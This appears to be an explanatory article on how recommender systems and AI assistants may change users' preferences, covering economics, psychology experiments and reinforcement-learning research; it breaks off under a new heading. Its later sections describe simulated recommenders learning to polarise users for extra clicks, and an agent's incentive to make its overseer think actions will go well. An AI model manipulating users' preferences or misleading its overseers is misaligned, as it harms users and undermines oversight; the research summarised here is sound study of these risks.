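# How AI and immersive technologies change what people want, and what this means for systems built to serve user preferences

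## What does it mean to assume that preferences are stable?

Developers build many AI systems to give people what they want. Video platforms rank clips by how likely a user is to watch them, companies train chatbots on people's judgements of which answer is better, and online shops order their pages by what each visitor seems likely to buy. These systems all need some measure of what a person wants, and developers usually treat that want as something that already exists and only has to be found. But people's wants also change with age, habit, experience and the people around them. Software that people use for hours a day may change them too, as may virtual reality, which replaces what the user sees with a simulated scene. Researchers who study preference change in AI ask when this happens, how to tell, and what a system built to satisfy preferences ought to do about it.

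Suppose Ruth opens an account on a video platform in January. She looks for documentaries about railways and bridges, watches most of them to the end, and skips the short clips. By December she rarely finishes a documentary and spends most evenings watching clips of strangers arguing in car parks. Her viewing has changed, but it is unclear whether her preferences have. She may have come to like arguments more than bridges. Or she may have run out of good bridge documentaries, discovered that the clips are funnier than they look, or become too tired by December to watch anything longer than two minutes. Her viewing history fits all of these explanations, and software that treats what she watches as a measure of what she likes will respond to all of them in the same way.

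### Kinds of preference

A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* describes preferences as subjective, comparative evaluations. If Ruth prefers white bread to wholemeal, she ranks one above the other, but white bread need not actually be better. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines the word more widely to include automatic and unconscious likings. This wider definition suits software because few people deliberate before tapping on a thumbnail.

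A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. Ruth's loyalty card shows that she buys white bread every week, so the supermarket concludes that she prefers it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice and dropping all reference to mental states, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not go that far. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, and it can differ from the revealed one. In a survey, Ruth ticks wholemeal. Neither kind of evidence is fully reliable, because people do not always answer honestly, the wording of a question can sway them, and their behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what they want.

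Ruth may also wish that she liked wholemeal bread. This is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Franklin and colleagues give a more serious example: people who have racist or sexist instincts and want to be rid of them. A preference-change preference is about how a preference forms or changes. Ruth would be content to acquire the taste by eating wholemeal for a month. But she would object if the supermarket had instilled it by flashing images on a screen too briefly for her to notice, even though she would end up with the preference she had wished for.

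Preference change means a lasting change in how a person ranks options. If Ruth buys wholemeal bread because the white has sold out, she is only responding to what is on the shelf. If she buys it because she read a leaflet about fibre, she may be using better information to pursue the health she always cared about.

### How a preference becomes a number

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user, usually by predicting what the user will click, watch or buy. Platforms base these predictions mainly on past behaviour. According to Franklin and colleagues, platforms have largely abandoned systems that relied on users' own ratings, because those systems predicted behaviour less well. Many platforms also use collaborative filtering, which assumes that a user will like what people with similar histories or backgrounds liked.

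The software then scores each candidate video. It might estimate a 60 per cent chance that Ruth will click on a car-park clip and watch for two minutes, and a 20 per cent chance that she will click on a documentary and watch for twenty. The documentary ranks higher if the platform scores by expected viewing time, at 4 minutes against 1.2, but the clip ranks higher if it scores by clicks. Clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits are all called engagement, and someone at the company has to decide which of them to use as a proxy for what Ruth wants.

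Developers of chatbots and other assistants often start from people's judgements instead. They ask people to rate or compare answers, and use the results to train a reward model, a program that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. They then train the assistant by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it by trial and error towards answers with high predicted ratings.

One template covers both cases. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write it as a sum over the steps of an interaction:

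R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here s₀ is the situation at the start, a₀ is what the system does, s₁ is the situation that results, and so on until the last step. R is the reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and training raises the expected total. Using the same R at every step assumes that preferences are stable. If developers fitted R to Ruth's judgements in January, the system still applies those judgements in December. If R measures engagement, the December figures reflect Ruth as she is in December, but the total adds them to January's as if she had not changed.

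Platforms can retrain their recommenders on recent behaviour to keep up with Ruth's changing taste. This helps with prediction, but it treats each change as new information about Ruth and doesn't account for the possibility that the ranking helped cause the change.

Critics find this assumption in most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human preferences. Carroll and colleagues say that existing alignment techniques generally assume a single static reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that most methods treat a person's preferences as static and independent of other people's. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, still report that most approaches infer and optimise fixed targets. These sources all criticise the assumption, but the formula supports their description because it has no term for a change in Ruth's preferences.

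### The case for stable tastes

The assumption that preferences are stable has a serious defence that predates recommender systems. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ in important ways between people. They held that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, in the broad sense of both terms.

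Stigler and Becker argue that people want things such as the enjoyment of music or social standing, which they produce by combining goods like concert tickets or jackets with time and skill. Each of these things has a "shadow price", the money and time a person needs to produce a little more of it. Suppose someone listens to good music and finds that she wants more and more of it. Stigler and Becker say that her past listening has built up a stock of musical understanding, which they call consumption capital, so an hour of listening now yields more enjoyment. She consumes more because the shadow price of enjoyment has fallen, as people generally do when a price falls, while how much she values musical enjoyment relative to everything else has not changed.

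Heroin has the opposite effect. The user wants euphoria, but each dose depletes the capital he uses to produce it, so the same euphoria takes more heroin the longer he goes on. He ends up with less euphoria. But if his demand for it is inelastic, meaning that he cuts back only a little as it takes more heroin to produce, he uses more heroin to get even that smaller amount. His tastes again stay the same.

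The same reasoning applies to Ruth's evenings. She may now know the regulars and the running jokes, and so get more out of every hour of clips. Or she may get less out of each clip than she used to, and so need more of them. Her viewing time goes up in both cases.

Advertising was the hardest case for Stigler and Becker's thesis that tastes are stable, because economists such as John Kenneth Galbraith held that its whole purpose was to create desires. Stigler and Becker answer that it supplies knowledge, "real or fancied", about what a product will do for the buyer. For example, a shopper who expects a £100 jacket to bring her two units of prestige would pay £50 for each. If an advertisement leads her to expect four units, the price of each falls to £25, and she becomes more willing to buy the jacket even though her tastes have not changed.

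Assuming stable preferences is useful because an economist who can't attribute behaviour to a change of taste has to find another cause, and that cause often leads to a prediction. For example, Stigler and Becker expect a lasting change in surroundings to alter young people's behaviour more than old people's, because the old have more know-how tied to the previous conditions and fewer years in which to benefit from acquiring new know-how. Saying only that tastes changed would not lead to this prediction. A designer can likewise ask what Ruth has learned before concluding that she wants different things.

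The weakness of assuming constant tastes is that the assumption is very hard to refute. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. An economist who can posit any hidden stock of capital can reconcile almost any history of behaviour with unchanged preferences, but some of these explanations are hard to believe. For example, it would be odd if heroin depleted users' "euphoric capital" but left all their preferences unchanged, since the drug acts on the brain, where preferences presumably have their basis.

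Even if they are right in every case, it does not follow that a platform may bring about any change it likes, and their treatment of heroin shows why. On their model, a user who accurately foresees the consequences and takes the drug anyway is better off than he would be if somebody stopped him. That verdict depends entirely on his foresight. By "harmful" addiction they mean only that use depletes the capital, without judging whether it is wise. In the advertising case, the model works just as well when the buyer's belief is false. So even if we agree to describe Ruth's year as a change in capital and knowledge, we still have to ask whether the platform reduced her ability to enjoy a long film, whether she saw that coming, and whether the platform misled her about what the clips would give her.

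Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. They agree that it would be strange to count a change of belief as a change in what someone wants, and they doubt that a man's preferences have changed when he refuses a second breakfast because he is full. A designer can therefore treat beliefs as part of the situation instead of part of the reward function. But she must still choose an objective that doesn't let the system raise its score by deceiving the user, and that choice is a judgement about what the system may do to people.

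Another way to keep preferences fixed is to say that Ruth liked arguments all along and discovered this over the year. Some such cases surely exist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that this explanation leaves out people whose preferences, even when well informed, change through drift, their own decision or a transforming experience. The explanation is also convenient for a platform, because anything the platform causes Ruth to want then counts as something it helped her discover.

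### Telling the explanations apart

An observed shift like Ruth's has four broad explanations. She may have new information. She may face different options, because the platform promotes other videos or because she now watches on a phone during a longer commute. The shift may be noise from a bad month, a nephew who borrows the account, or the way somebody worded a question. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence of such effects. Hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they weigh risks, and people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Finally, her preferences may really have changed. More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

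Three tests help to separate them. One is a randomised comparison, in which the platform randomly assigns users to the ordinary feed or an alternative, such as a chronological feed, and researchers compare the groups at the end. Comparing Ruth in January with Ruth in December is not enough, because her new job, the winter or anything else that happened to her that year could also explain the difference. When large groups are assigned at random, these other influences average out, and any remaining difference is due to the feed.

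The comparison does not show what the feed altered. To find that out, researchers need to measure choices in a neutral setting away from the platform, with the same twenty videos and descriptions for everyone, no autoplay and no counts of other people's likes. They can also let members of both groups sample each kind of video first, so that neither group knows something the other does not. Finally, to test whether any change persists, they switch off the influence, wait, and offer the choice again.

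| Explanation | Do randomly assigned groups differ while using their feeds? | Do they differ in a neutral setting? | Do they differ weeks after the feeds stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Yes | Yes, until both groups know the same things | Usually, until people forget or catch up |
| Different options | Yes | No | No |
| Noise or a passing state | Only if the feed causes the state | Only if the state has not yet worn off | No |
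| Preference change | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As the table shows, a lasting difference in choices is weak evidence that a preference has changed, because a fact that Ruth learned in March may still guide her in December. There is also no natural length of time to wait before checking. A difference that vanishes overnight was probably a mood, but one that fades over six months may have been a real preference that later experience changed again. Asking people to choose can also affect what they choose, so both groups need identical questions. If the questions bias both groups equally, the difference between them will stay roughly the same.

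Studies of this kind need to measure preferences, whereas platforms ordinarily measure behaviour. In 2022, Franklin and colleagues called for experiments that vary people's surroundings, abilities or behaviour in a controlled way and record what happens to their preferences. Even a perfect experiment would not refute Stigler and Becker. If the groups still chose differently from the same videos, with the same facts in front of them, weeks after the feeds had stopped, accumulated skill at enjoying car-park arguments could explain the difference as well as a change in preferences could. A designer does not need to settle which explanation is right, because either way the feed has had a lasting effect on what its users choose.

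## How do choosing and being exposed to things change what people want?

Every evening Ruth picks some clips and skips others. She sees the same faces and formats repeatedly, and the platform sometimes asks whether she liked something. Psychologists have found evidence that choosing, repeated exposure and even answering a question can each affect what people say they want. Habit may also affect it, as may people's tendency to infer what they like from their own behavior. Most of these effects turned out to be smaller than the first experiments suggested, and part of the apparent change in preferences was measurement error.

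### Choosing

According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when what they think conflicts with what they have done. Someone who chooses a toaster over a lamp still knows what was good about the lamp, and can ease the discomfort by deciding that the lamp was never that nice. *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) tested this on 225 women studying at the University of Minnesota. Each woman rated eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. She could then choose one of two of them as payment. Brehm said he had picked the pair at random, but he had picked two articles that she had rated either similarly or further apart. He boxed the one she chose, put it with her belongings, and later asked her to rate all eight again.

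Among the women who read nothing further about the two articles on offer and had given them similar ratings, the chosen article's rating rose by 0.26 points and the rejected one's fell by 0.66, so the gap widened by 0.92. These figures are corrected for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back towards the middle. A separate group received an article as a gift, without choosing, and rated it no higher afterwards.

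Psychologists had repeated this "free-choice" experiment for half a century before Chen and Risen pointed out, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), that it can show a shift even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people rate both a toaster and a lamp 6. Ratings are rough, so equal ratings can hide a small difference. Say fifty of them really like the toaster at 6.5 and the lamp at 5.5, and the other fifty the reverse. Everyone then picks the item they like more. When they rate both again, their rating errors average out, so the chosen item averages 6.5 and the rejected one 5.5. The gap has grown from 0 to 1, although nobody's preferences have changed. If one person in five picks the wrong item, the gap still averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

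Brehm's precautions do not remove this problem. In his gift group, owning an article did not raise its rating, but receiving a gift reveals nothing about a person's tastes, so the objection also predicts no rise. He excluded 48 women who chose the article they had rated lower, and reported that their ratings had, if anything, also moved in favour of what they chose. Fixed preferences would produce that too, since a woman who picks the lower-rated lamp probably liked it more than her first rating suggested. Fixed preferences can also explain the larger shifts after close choices. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found a clear shift after difficult choices and hardly any after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts.

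The same mistake can affect experiments that record only choices. In one experiment, four-year-olds chose between two of three things they had rated equally, and then between the one they had rejected and the third. They took the rejected thing 37 per cent of the time. That would suggest their tastes had changed if children with unchanged tastes took it 50 per cent of the time, but Chen and Risen explain why the right comparison is lower. If a child picks an apple over a banana, the child probably ranks those two and a cherry in one of three ways: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana or cherry–apple–banana. The cherry beats the banana in two of them, so if the three rankings are equally common, children whose tastes never change will take the banana over the cherry about 33 per cent of the time.

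Chen and Risen also offer a general proof. It assumes that ratings are right on average but imperfect, and that choices depend at least partly on preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, reply that the theorem is mathematically incorrect, although they can recover it with a qualification. One weak step is the assumption that two things rated two points apart will, on average, be two points apart when rated again. Part of a measured gap is usually due to chance, so the second gap tends to be smaller, which works against the widening. The example of the toaster and the lamp still holds because they started with equal ratings and had no gap to shrink.

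Chen and Risen's experiments don't depend on the proof. In the first, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had initially ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings, and half made it after the second, when it could no longer affect their rankings. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when students chose between the rankings and 0.94 when they chose afterward, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

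Other researchers designed a choice that could not reflect participants' existing tastes. In an experiment that Izuma and Murayama describe, participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen showed only nonsense strings. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen. Their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice.

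Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that dealt with the objection and estimated an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional design. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and estimated the effect at 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no sign that publication bias explained the result. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* found no change in an experiment where participants explicitly compared the items. But 43 studies are better evidence than one, so choosing probably does change preferences a little. Kanwal and Tran add that this happens mostly when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. If that is right, Ruth's choices between two clips she has never heard of should affect her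 tastes more than her choice between a clip and a bridge documentary.

It is less clear whether the change lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an old experiment on job choices in which the expected shift appeared after fifteen minutes and was gone after ninety. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still favoured the holiday destinations they had chosen three years earlier. Izuma and Murayama doubt that the study's control comparison was adequate. The control choices came three years after the first ratings, when people's choices may have become more or less erratic, and the original researchers did not report a significant difference from these controls at the three-year mark.

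### Exposure

People may also come to like something simply because they have seen it before. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed participants nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of men they didn't know, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. Participants guessed that the words and characters they had seen more often meant something better, and they expected to like the more familiar men more. Zajonc called this the effect of "mere" exposure because participants received no reward and learned nothing useful about what they saw.

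Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments found an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking, which means exposure accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in liking. A 2017 meta-analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking first rises with the number of exposures and then falls, which is consistent with people getting bored.

A platform controls what its users see more directly than it controls almost anything else about them, but the results of the classic exposure experiments may not apply there. Those experiments used things that participants had no opinion about, and participants had to look at whatever the experimenter showed them. Ruth had opinions about bridges and could scroll past the arguments. The platform also shows her more of what she already watches, so if exposure and liking are correlated in its records,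 either could have caused the other.

### Answering a question

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form a preference only when asked about it, whereas both lines of research suppose that they already have one. As Kanwal and Tran summarise this work, what people appear to prefer depends on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. In the best-known case, from Slovic's work with Sarah Lichtenstein, people consider two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a larger prize. Many choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. A designer who used their choices to infer which bet they prefer would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who used their prices.

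In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested how arbitrary people's valuations can be. They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would buy various products at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", meaning that people's valuations were sensible relative to one another even though a meaningless number had strongly influenced their overall level.

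The keyboard figures look unusually large compared with those from later experiments. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects of this kind with ordinary goods and lotteries, and a 2014 replication by Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List also found a weaker effect than the original. Slovic's broader point doesn't depend on the size of this one effect. If Ruth has no settled view on how much she likes car-park arguments, her star ratings, her use of a thumbs-up button and her viewing record may suggest three different preferences, and the effect of redesigning the buttons could look like a change in her taste.

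### How often people change their answers anyway

To tell whether a technology has changed people's preferences, researchers need to know how much people's answers vary without it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by showing people pairs of imaginary patients and asking which should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts, such as the patient's number of dependents, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

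When pairs were repeated, the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour, and also less consistent when they weighed many facts at once or took longer to decide.

To separate a change of mind from noise, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. They then checked how often the models from different sessions predicted the same decision. If Ruth's answers vary but her models predict the same decisions, she is probably applying the same principles unevenly. If the predictions differ, her principles may have changed. Agreement between models declined slightly as the time between sessions grew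 (a correlation of −0.12). Splitting the participants at the median on both measures gave 147 people with steadier answers and steadier models, 153 who were less steady on both, and about 50 in each of the mixed groups.

The method doesn't separate the two cleanly. A model fitted to 60 erratic answers will be erratic too, so the 153 may include many people who were only careless. This group also showed a growing shift in the weights they gave to each fact, but the measure of that shift adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can't fall. Over the sessions, the people with steadier answers relied more and more on the single fact that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have worked out what they really thought, or may just have been tired. A designer would want an AI system to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but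 the choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

These percentages come from laypeople making hypothetical decisions over about a week, and 1,410 people had started the study. Tastes in video may be more or less steady than judgements about kidneys, but noise of this size could easily mislead someone studying a platform. Suppose that 1,000 users are asked in January and again in December whether they prefer documentaries or clips. Half truly prefer each, nobody's preference changes, and everyone has a 20 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer in each survey. In January 500 people say "documentaries", of whom 400 truly prefer them and 100 have answered wrongly. In December only 340 of those 500 say it again. A researcher who followed only those 500 would conclude that the platform had converted 32 per cent of them to clips, and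 would miss the 160 people who had apparently switched the other way. A comparison group that answered the same two surveys without using the feed would show the same 32 per cent.

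## Why would a recommender system change its users' preferences if nobody told it to?

A recommender can change what people want in two ways, even if its developers designed it only to maximize clicks. First, without any planning, it can show a user what she already likes best, which makes her like it more, so it shows her even more of it. Second, a system that optimizes for clicks far enough into the future can get more of them by changing the user's tastes now. Researchers have demonstrated both in models and simulations, but they usually built in the assumption that recommendations influence users.

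### Feedback without planning

Suppose a user favours A over B with a probability of 0.60. The system shows her only A because she is more likely to click on it, and each showing closes 1 per cent of the gap between her current probability and 1. The first showing raises it to 0.604. After n showings it is

1 − 0.40 × 0.99ⁿ

which comes to about 0.76 after 50. At no point did the system look beyond the next click. A balanced feed would have changed her as well. If the system had alternated between A and B, and each showing of B had closed 1 per cent of the gap to 0, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56.

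Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when a loop like this runs to an extreme. They represent a user's interest in an item as a number with no upper or lower limit, and call the interest degenerate if its distance from its starting point eventually exceeds any finite bound. Degeneracy is "weak" if the interest may keep returning towards its starting point, and "strong" if it stays away. They prove that strong degeneracy follows if each showing can move interest only by a limited amount and, on average, raises high interest and lowers low interest by at least some fixed amount. Interest drifts this way when a click raises it and a failure to click lowers it, because keen users mostly click and bored ones mostly don't. The result also covers quantities confined to a range, so the user whose probability creeps from 0.60 towards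 1 counts as degenerate too.

People may not meet these conditions. In the simplest version of the model, interest after each showing is (1 + k) times the previous interest plus a constant b. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially, but if k is between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k. The exposure experiments in which liking rose and then fell suggest that people sometimes get bored before their interest becomes extreme. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can't observe its users' true interests, so it would struggle to tell which case applies.

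They also simulated a recommender that chose five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. Although a click lowered the user's interest in roughly half the items, four of the five algorithms soon concentrated on the five items that reinforced her interest most. Her interests changed fastest under an algorithm that had perfect information about which items these were, and slowest under one that recommended at random. Adding a little noise to an algorithm that always showed her current favourites sped up the change, because it helped the algorithm find items that reinforced her interest faster. A constant supply of new items stopped the runaway interest for algorithms that kept exploring, but not for the two with perfect information.

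Later models let users respond to the recommender's influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that users who notice the influence and cut back can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions while still benefiting from the platform. In other models, the feedback keeps people's preferences from changing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate personal assistants that keep a running average of each user's past values and pull the user towards it. When circumstances change, a strong pull can leave people with values that no longer suit their situation. Neither result comes from data on real users.

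A feed can narrow without any change in the user's taste. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how recommendations affect users' behaviour, which becomes training data for the next recommendations, so that popular items become more and more dominant. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that this bias can arise even if preferences stay the same. A feed can also change because the system has corrected a mistake. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, explains that a temporary campaign to promote one category could alter users' feeds after it ended because the system had underestimated their interest in that category and learned from their responses. If a user's feed is full of arguments about car parks by December, the platform may have changed her interests, or it may have corrected a low estimate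 it made in January.

### When changing the user pays

Suppose that a user's current tastes yield 5 clicks a day. The system could show her something else for ten days, during which she would click only twice a day, but her taste would change and she would click 8 times a day afterward. After ten days the system would have 20 clicks instead of 50. It would then gain 3 a day and catch up on day 20, when both plans would have produced 100 clicks. By day 30 it would have 180 clicks instead of 150. Changing her taste therefore produces more clicks only if the system counts clicks beyond day 20.

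The number of days a system counts is its optimisation horizon. A myopic system counts only the immediate reward, so it chooses 5 clicks over 2 and doesn't influence her preferences. A 30-day horizon creates an influence incentive, meaning that every optimal policy makes her preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Developers often use a discount factor instead of a cut-off, so that each day's clicks count for a fixed fraction of the previous day's. If the system runs indefinitely, changing her preferences produces a higher discounted total of clicks once that fraction exceeds about 0.933.

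The two mechanisms can also combine. Suppose chance or ordinary feedback has already taken the user through five of the ten days. Only five days of loss remain, so finishing the change produces a net gain over any horizon longer than ten days. In general, finishing produces a net gain when the horizon is more than twice the number of days left.

A recommender system may get more clicks by changing a user's tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons: a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. In their simulation, long-horizon training shifted preferences more than myopic training, although both shifted them. They chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive to change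 preferences.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a system that learned a strategy of this kind by trial and error. It recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and earned a point per click. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. Whenever the system showed a left-wing or right-wing user an article from the opposing side, the user became, on average, more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance.

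With left-wing users, the trained system spent most of the first quarter of the session testing left-wing and centrist articles to identify their politics. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles and got extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, it recommended what that user already liked. This contrast is good evidence that the system was exploiting its influence, since experimentation alone would have looked similar for everyone.

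Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation. They based it on research in which people who saw opposing views on social media sometimes became more polarised, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. They also found that a crude strategy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks as the manipulative one. They find the result more worrying for this reason, because repeated training kept producing the manipulative strategy when another was almost as good. It also means that the incentive to manipulate was weak, so a platform in this position could forbid the manipulative strategy and lose few clicks.

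### From incentive to behaviour

A recommender with an incentive to change users' preferences will not necessarily learn to do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a method that provably converges on the best strategy in a problem as small as theirs. Large recommenders use neural networks, which are not guaranteed to find the best strategy.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes having an incentive from learning to act on it and actually acting on it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the mix of data it receives, for example when a recommender makes its users easier to predict or drives away the unpredictable ones. An incentive to cause such a change is "present" if doing so would improve the system's score. It is "revealed" if the system would learn to do it, given enough capacity and training,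 and otherwise it is "hidden". It is "pursued" if the system actually does it. In the earlier example, the extra clicks after day 20 make the incentive present whatever the training horizon, but training that ignores the future should keep it hidden.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether training an algorithm only on immediate reward stops it from pursuing later reward. In one test, an algorithm could take an extra half point in each round, but doing so lost it a full point in the next. An algorithm that counts only immediate reward should take the half point every time, and simple ones nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners then often gave up the half point, although each was still training only on its immediate reward. Those that happened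 to give it up scored better over several rounds, so they were more likely to be kept and copied. Another common algorithm, Q-learning, learned to give up the half point in three of five runs without any such selection. Because it usually repeated its previous action, it tended to give up the half point in high-scoring rounds, and it credited that action for the higher scores.

They then built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always increases interest in its topic, and users who like the top article come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests also moved faster and further. The extra movement appeared only in learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the model, so their finding is that changing the training method can increase it even when the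 objective stays the same. They also tried rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

More recent work on AI agents supports part of this approach. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to ignore its future rewards, while an overseer scores each action by how well it is likely to turn out. The agent then has no incentive to set up later rewards, though it still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well.

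A system must also be able to learn the strategy from its training data. Suppose a platform shows each user the unfamiliar content on a random 5 per cent of days. The chance that a particular user sees it ten days in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, so even a platform with a billion users would probably have no example to learn from. If the user's taste changes only on the tenth day, the data contain no sign of the eventual increase in clicks. But if it changes a little each day, users who saw the content on two or three days will click slightly more afterwards, and a system could extrapolate from them. Gradual changes are therefore easier for a recommender to discover than sudden ones.

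Real recommenders face this limit because they can't experiment as freely as simulated ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a YouTube system published in 2019 that used reinforcement learning to choose from around a million videos. The system could observe a reward only by showing a video to a real person, so it could not generate its own sequences to learn from. It also controlled only which videos entered the ranking process, while other software decided the final page.

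Simulated users could loosen this restriction. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders with a model that predicts how people will respond, and has the recommenders interact with that model for ten turns as a diagnostic. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, the predicted engagement changed accordingly. This shows that the model responds to a user's history, but not that it can predict how ten days of new content would change her. The paper calls the simulator a useful proxy and not an oracle. If such simulators could accurately predict how tastes change, a recommender could find strategies that no real user had experienced.

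### What platforms have published

Platforms have been trying for years to optimise recommendations over longer periods. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a live YouTube test comparing a system that maximised total engagement over a set number of days with a production model that optimised immediate reward. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system that Google deployed on YouTube. It combines short-term predictions into a list of recommendations designed to maximise long-term satisfaction. These papers show that YouTube has used long-term objectives, though its current system may work differently.

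*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), from Spotify, comes closest to describing an open attempt to change what users are disposed to do. It says that platforms almost always train recommenders on short-term measures, and describes a podcast recommender that Spotify built to optimize for the long term instead. Its designers assumed that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction largely by forming "item-level listening habits", such as regularly returning to the same podcast. Such a habit could be a new preference, in the broad sense that includes automatic ones, or a convenient way for someone to hear more of what she has always liked.

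Other long-term objectives cover much shorter periods than the name suggests. *RecoMind* (2025) tested reinforcement learning against a one-step system on a video platform with 40 million users, and counted rewards only within a single session. People watched 8.85 per cent more videos, and "long" watches, defined as at least ten seconds, rose by 15.81 per cent. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest system that predicts whether people will return to saved images on the same day or within seven days. In a test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by roughly 1 to 1.4 per cent. A seven-day horizon would rule out the ten-day change in the example, but not one that took three days. The gains may not reflect any change in tastes, because better predictions of existing tastes would also produce more clicks.

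How far ahead a recommender is designed to look may not be the only time horizon that matters, because companies also compare versions of their software and tend to keep the one that performs best. Pinterest's test, for example, ran for two months. Krueger and colleagues studied a similar kind of selection between learners, in which short-sighted learners ended up behaving as if they had looked ahead. A company's selection is much weaker because it compares only a few versions at a time. But if one version happened to change people's tastes in a way that brought them back more often within two months, the company would have a reason to keep it, even without knowing why it performed better.

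## Have recommender systems been shown to change what real users want?

Experiments have shown that recommender systems can change the ratings people give and some of their political opinions. It is less clear that they cause lasting changes in taste. Researchers have usually measured the outcome during the treatment or within a day of it, so their results don't show how much of the change would have lasted.

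### Ratings and prices

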